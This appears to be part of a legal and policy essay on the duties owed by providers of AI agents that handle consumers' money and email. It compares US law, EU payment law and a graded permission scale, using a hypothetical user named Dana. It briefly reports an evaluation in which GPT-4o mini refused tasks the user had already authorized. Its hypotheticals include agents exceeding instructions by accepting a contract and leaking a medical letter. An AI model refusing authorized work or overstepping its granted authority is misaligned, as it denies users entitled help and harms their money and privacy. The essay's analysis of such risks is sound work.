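The draft overstates section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act when it says that users can reject a transaction if the agent gave them no chance to review and correct it. That section of the model law protects only someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent, for example by typing 10 instead of 1 at an automated checkout with no way to go back. It also requires prompt notice of the mistake. In the duplicate sale, the software made the error and Dana typed nothing. A provider that adopted the draft would be giving her a right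 that the statute may not give.

Companies do accept such duties when their customers need them to. A lawyer who shares a client's secrets with an outsider can lose the right to keep them out of court, but a 1961 decision, *United States v. Kovel*, protects some communications with a person who is helping the lawyer as an agent. Daniel Greenwood's Loyal Agent Evals reports that legal software companies therefore often agree to act as a law firm's agent, with strict limits on how they use its data. It suggests that AI companies could sell consumers the same protection at a higher price. But a customer paying $20 a month has little bargaining power, whereas a law firm can refuse to buy without that protection. The plan might also limit loyalty to people who can afford the higher price.

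A provider would also need software that lets it keep the promise. Loyal Agent Evals gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, a contract of this kind and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. The model offered the user a chance to confirm in all 40, but an AI judge passed its overall response in only 33. In some of the failures, the model refused tasks that the user had already authorized, which would breach the primary duty in the draft. The model passed the only two scenarios that tested whether it could resist a conflict of interest, but two scenarios are far too few to support a promise of loyalty to 10,000 customers.

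## Matching duties to levels of permission

A provider that accepts a legal agent's duties still has to know how much it owes, because software that can only read Dana's balance can do less damage than software that can empty her account. The views described so far could be combined into one scale, on which a company owes more as its software's permissions grow. EU payment law has worked this way since 2018, though its scale has few levels.

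### Reading accounts and starting payments in the EU

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) distinguishes between companies that only read a customer's payment accounts and companies that start payments from them. A budgeting app that collects balances from three banks is an "account information service." An app that tells Dana's bank to pay the roofer is a "payment initiation service" and must never hold her money. The table compares both with a company that carries out payments itself.

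| | Reads accounts | Starts payments | Carries out payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's permission | Registration | Full authorization | Full authorization |
| Starting capital | None | €50,000 | €125,000 for most services |
| Insurance or a similar guarantee | For unauthorized or fraudulent access to account data | For unauthorized, failed or late payments | No liability insurance, but it must safeguard customers' money |
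| Main liability | Misuse of the data | Payments that go wrong through its fault | Refunds to its customers |

If a customer never authorized a payment, the bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if a payment initiation service sent the instruction. The bank can then recover the money from the service if it was at fault. The service has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. The customer doesn't have to work out which company failed, and the service's insurance makes it more likely that the bank can collect.

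PSD2 also settles the kind of dispute that Pontera has with Fidelity, though only for payment accounts. A bank must give a registered or authorized service access even without a contract, and can refuse only if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorized access. In return, the service must identify itself to the bank.

PSD2 has no separate tier for software that chooses the payee itself, so its scale stops about where AI agents become hard to regulate. For most online payments, the customer has to confirm the exact amount and payee, and the service can't change either afterwards. Payment initiation is therefore close to level 1 on Dana's scale. If she confirmed the $900 payment without noticing that it was going to a stranger, the bank could say she had authorized it.

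Its replacement is nearly final. According to PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026), a third directive, PSD3, will cover authorization, capital and supervision, while a new Payment Services Regulation will govern how companies treat their customers. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee backed both laws on May 5 by large majorities. Both still needed formal adoption after that vote and will apply only 21 months after entering into force, so the tiers in the table will last until at least 2028.

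### Must a consumer's representative be a fiduciary?

US law has no equivalent tiers. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to the data that banks hold about them. In 2024, the CFPB issued a rule that would make banks share the data for free with any company that had the consumer's signed consent and accepted limits on its use. Each consent would last up to a year. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* gives the original compliance deadlines as April 2026 for the largest institutions and April 2030 for the smallest.

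The rule covers bank accounts and credit cards but not Dana's investments. It sets data-security standards for the companies that receive the data but doesn't require them to hold a license, capital or insurance. The data include account and routing numbers, which a company can use to start a payment, so permission to read an account is much less clearly separated from permission to pay from it than in the EU.

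Dodd-Frank defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual." Agents and trustees are fiduciaries. In August 2025, the CFPB asked in its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* whether a representative must be one too. It also asked whether such a requirement would make it harder for new companies to compete with banks, and how being a fiduciary affects a company's incentive to spend on security.

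In *On Reconsideration*, Morrison Foerster expects the answer to matter for payments by AI agents. If a representative must be a fiduciary, Dana's provider would have to accept duties of loyalty and care to demand her bank data under section 1033. Those duties would begin at level 0, as they do under the loyalty view.

The CFPB received 13,981 comments. Banks wanted to limit the term "representative" to fiduciaries, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Comment Letter* described data companies' relationships with consumers as "often premised on monetizing that consumer's data." Fintech companies answered that "representative" must mean something different from "agent" and "trustee," or Congress would have had no reason to add it. According to Orrick's *The CFPB's PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025), the nonprofit Financial Health Network thought the 2024 rule required more of these companies than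 fiduciary law in some respects and less in others.

The banks' reading would help consumers only if data companies responded by becoming fiduciaries. The companies might instead negotiate private contracts with banks or keep asking customers for their passwords, and owe those customers no more than before. The banks' reading would also give banks a reason to turn competitors away.

Some companies that want an agent's access say little about an agent's duties. In InvestmentNews' *Pontera insists no 'gray area' in supporting advice for 401(k) investors* (2025), a Pontera executive says that consumers expressly authorize the company "to act as their agent." The executive also says that Pontera is not subject to regulation because it offers no financial advice. If Pontera is an agent in the legal sense, it owes its customers loyalty whether or not it is regulated.

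The federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky blocked the 2024 rule on October 29, 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) interpreted "representative" in light of the words around it, so the term probably refers to someone in a position like an agent's or a trustee's. The ruling was a preliminary judgment about who was likely to win, and the court could still rule differently.

The CFPB, which was running short of money, first planned a quick interim rule. It returned to the ordinary process in January 2026 after receiving $145 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). An appeals court put the case on hold in March. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that by early August the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review.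 Such reviews normally take at most 90 days. The proposal does not appear to be public yet, so the question about fiduciaries remains open.

### Duties and limits at each level

Rida describes a longer scale for AI agents under EU law. At the lowest level, the agent fills a shopping cart and waits for the user to approve the purchase. At the next level it handles routine purchases within a budget, and then it acts under a mandate that a shop can verify. At the highest level, it compares, books, pays and forwards the invoice by itself, subject to budgets, lists of approved services and a kill switch. The scale ranks agents by how much they do alone, so it has no obvious place for an agent that holds a password with full access but is only allowed to give advice.

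A permission scale for Dana's case has to rate what her credential allows separately from what she asks the provider to do. If she shares her retirement-plan password but asks only for recommendations, the provider should protect her account as a level 4 company would, even though its job is only to advise her, like a level 0 company's.

The next table shows what four of the views would add at each level. "L" marks a duty that US law already places on some brokers, advisers, financial companies or human agents. Extending such a duty to an AI provider outside those groups would usually require a new law or court decision. "P" marks a proposal that goes further.

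| Level | Discretion | Access | Authority | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: recommend | Study an investment before recommending it (L) | Protect the account data (L) | Read and advise only (L) | Serve the user's interest and disclose conflicts (L) |
| 1: prepare orders | Explain each order's risks (L) | Nothing more, if the token can't submit orders (L) | Prepare what the user asked for (L) | Don't steer the user through the approval screen (P) |
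| 2: execute within limits | Get written authorization (L) | Nothing more, if the token only allows ordinary trading (L) | Stay within the limits and pay for any excess (L) | Test the agent for bias (P) |
| 3: decide in a capped account | Monitor the account and manage it to suit the user's goals (L) | Same as level 2 (L) | Use the skill the job requires (L) | Report disloyal trades to a regulator (P) |
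| 4: full access | Same as level 3, for every account the agent manages (L) | Use a qualified custodian and arrange yearly surprise examinations (L) | Get express permission to withdraw money (P) | Same as level 3, for every account (P) |

The tool view has no column because its result barely changes with the level of permission. Dana always bears the loss, and the software's provider owes her at most reasonable care in building it. The account provider's consent determines whether the agent may enter, so the scale applies only once that consent is given.

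Many of these duties would be hard to keep without technical limits. A provider can't reliably promise that its agent will never spend more than $2,000 if only the agent enforces the limit. Ramil and colleagues list three ways an agent can exceed its authority: using a permission it doesn't have, overspending its budget, and acting after its time has run out. A broker can block all three by checking the token. Everything in the table below is a proposal, although some brokers already offer several of the limits.

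| Level | Technical limits | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read-only token that expires, and a log of what the agent read and advised | The user, unless the provider was careless with the facts or had an undisclosed conflict |
| 1 | An approval page on the broker's own site, showing the order's effect on the whole account | The user, if the page was clear and left time to decide; otherwise the provider |
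| 2 | Spending caps, approved funds and an expiry date in the token, and a separate identity for the agent | The user within the limits, the provider beyond them, and the broker if it ignored a limit in its own token |
| 3 | Separate funds, no borrowing, and immediate revocation | The user for ordinary market losses, and the provider for careless or unsuitable trades |
| 4 | Withdrawals only to the user's own accounts, after a delay and a notice from the custodian | The provider for any transfer the user didn't authorize, and the custodian if it ignored a limit |

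The agent's separate identity matters at every level above 0. The provider must also be able to pay for its errors, which the EU addresses through insurance. Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance. This would protect Dana even if the company closed, but it would lock up money that a small company might not have.

### Dana's accounts on the scale

At level 0, suppose the agent recommends replacing the expensive retirement fund with one it says charges 0.1 percent a year. The agent relied on an old web page, and the fee is actually 0.4 percent, so Dana saves $360 a year instead of the $900 she expected. The provider's software could have checked the current fee in a moment, so the provider should bear the $540 shortfall each year until Dana can reasonably switch again. If the fee was right but the fund performed badly, Dana bears the loss.

 

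At level 1, the agent drafts an order to sell $48,000 of stocks instead of $4,800. If the approval page shows only the order, Dana has to spot the extra zero herself. A page that also shows the result would let her see that the sale will cut stocks from 62 percent of her savings to about 40 percent. If she approves the order after seeing that, the provider has a good argument that the mistake is hers.

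At level 2, Dana allows sales of up to $2,000 a month, with the proceeds going into three named funds. The $4,800 job takes three months, so the token should expire after three. That limits total sales to $6,000, compared with $24,000 if the token lasted a year. If the agent sells $3,000 in one month and stocks then rise 10 percent, the extra $1,000 sale costs her $100. The broker should pay if its own token contained the limit, and the provider should pay if the limit existed only in the agent's software.

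At level 3, the agent puts Dana's whole $5,000 account into one stock, which falls 20 percent, and she loses $1,000. If she had asked for a 60/40 mix and such a mix fell 2 percent over the same period, she would have lost $100 anyway, so the provider would owe her $900. If she had told the agent to speculate, she would have no claim merely because the stock fell.

Dana's full job shows a gap between levels 3 and 4. The agent has to trade in both of her accounts but never has to withdraw money. With a token that allowed trading in both and blocked withdrawals, the provider would owe level 3's duties over $200,000, without level 4's yearly examination. But Dana would lose the protection of the $5,000 cap, and a 20 percent loss would cost her $40,000. The provider's insurance should therefore depend on how much money the agent can trade as well as on its level.

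Dana needs level 4 only if the agent has to move money out. The custodian could then limit withdrawals to her own bank account and delay each one by a day. If a thief hijacked the agent and requested $30,000, the money could go only to Dana. These limits don't work if the agent uses a shared password that also lets it change the bank account on file.

### An agent with an email password

Suppose Dana gives an agent the password to her email and asks it to collect quotes for a new roof. The agent can make promises in her name and reveal what she has written. It can't spend money from the inbox, and rules on custody and discretionary trading don't apply.

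One roofer offers to do the job for $12,000, and the agent replies, "Yes, please go ahead." Another would have charged $9,500. The agent sent the message from Dana's address, so the first roofer can argue that relying on it was reasonable. If Dana has to honor the contract, the mistake costs her $2,500. On the authority view, the provider owes her that amount because she asked the agent only to collect quotes. Rida reaches a similar result for Europe, where a user whose agent exceeds clear instructions can turn to the company that supplied the tool.

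Exposure of private information is harder to put right than a bad trade. If the agent attaches a medical letter to a message to Dana's employer, nobody can make the employer forget it, and Dana may struggle to prove a financial loss. Because liability after the event helps her less here, the limits on the agent matter more.

The levels can be adapted to email:

- Level 0: read and summarize messages.
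- Level 1: draft replies for Dana to send.
- Level 2: send certain replies, such as meeting times, to people on an approved list.
- Level 3: write freely from a separate address that identifies the agent.
- Level 4: use the whole account, including deleting messages and changing its settings.

A spending cap makes no sense for email, but the email service could block attachments, limit the number of recipients and hold each message for ten minutes so that Dana can cancel it. The separate address at level 3 serves the same purpose as a separate brokerage account. It keeps the agent away from old messages and gives the roofer a reason to check before relying on a promise.

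Even level 0 can be dangerous, because many companies send password-reset links by email. An agent that can read a link and open it in a browser may be able to take over Dana's other accounts. The CFPB cites an FBI estimate that scams involving compromised business email caused $55 billion in losses between 2013 and 2023. A read-only email token may therefore need stronger security than a token that can trade $2,000 of funds. The loyalty view also matters at this level, since a provider with read-only access could still search Dana's messages for things to sell her.

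### Objections to grading

Companies may design products to stay just below the threshold for a stricter level. Suppose level 2 required insurance costing $30,000 a year and level 1 required none. A start-up with 1,000 customers could stay at level 1 and save $30 per customer by keeping an "Approve" button that users click without reading the request. A regulator can check whether the approvals are real decisions, but it can also reduce the jump in cost between levels. PSD2 bases the amount of insurance on a company's risks and the size of its business. If insurance cost $1 a year for every $1,000 that agents could move in a month, the same start-up would pay $2,000 a year for customers with $2,000 monthly limits, or $2 each, and would have little reason to avoid the requirement.

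A rule that attaches more duties to a higher level of permission is sometimes meant to encourage staying below that level, as when advisers give up the power to withdraw money. A company defeats that purpose if it changes the label but keeps the power.

Permissions can also change while the agent is working. Dana might connect it with a read-only token at 9:00, approve a request to trade at 9:05 and cancel that permission at 9:30, while the trading token keeps working until 10:00. The provider can use the log to check which permission applied to each trade, and it should answer for anything its agent does before the token stops working. The provider should have insurance and know Dana's tax position before its software can ask for permission to trade, because it can't buy insurance or learn her tax position in the five minutes before the agent starts trading.

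An agent's underlying model may change while its permissions stay the same. Ramil and colleagues treat swapping one model for another as a security threat and propose checking an agent's behavior against a recorded profile. When the provider makes the swap, it could limit the new model to a read-only token until the model passes the provider's tests.

The hardest objection to matching duties to levels of permission is that small permissions add up. The Kentucky court faced a version of this problem when banks argued that four parts of the 2024 data rule were riskier together than apart. The fintech trade group defending the rule replied that the CFPB had considered each part, and that grouping the complaints didn't create a new one. The court thought the banks were likely to win because the CFPB had not considered the four parts' cumulative effect on data security.

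Dana could run into the same problem with ten agents that can each sell $2,000 of investments a month, because together they could sell her entire $20,000 brokerage account in a month. Her broker can see all ten tokens and could set a combined limit. A provider that holds several of her permissions could also be required to assess them together, so that reading her email and trading in her account would rank higher together than as two separate low-level tasks.

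Neither solution works when permissions are spread across companies that can't see each other's permissions. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the Payment Services Regulation would require each bank to give customers a dashboard where they can see which companies have access to their accounts and withdraw that access. A dashboard at Dana's bank would not show her that another agent can read her email, or that a third has the password to her retirement plan.
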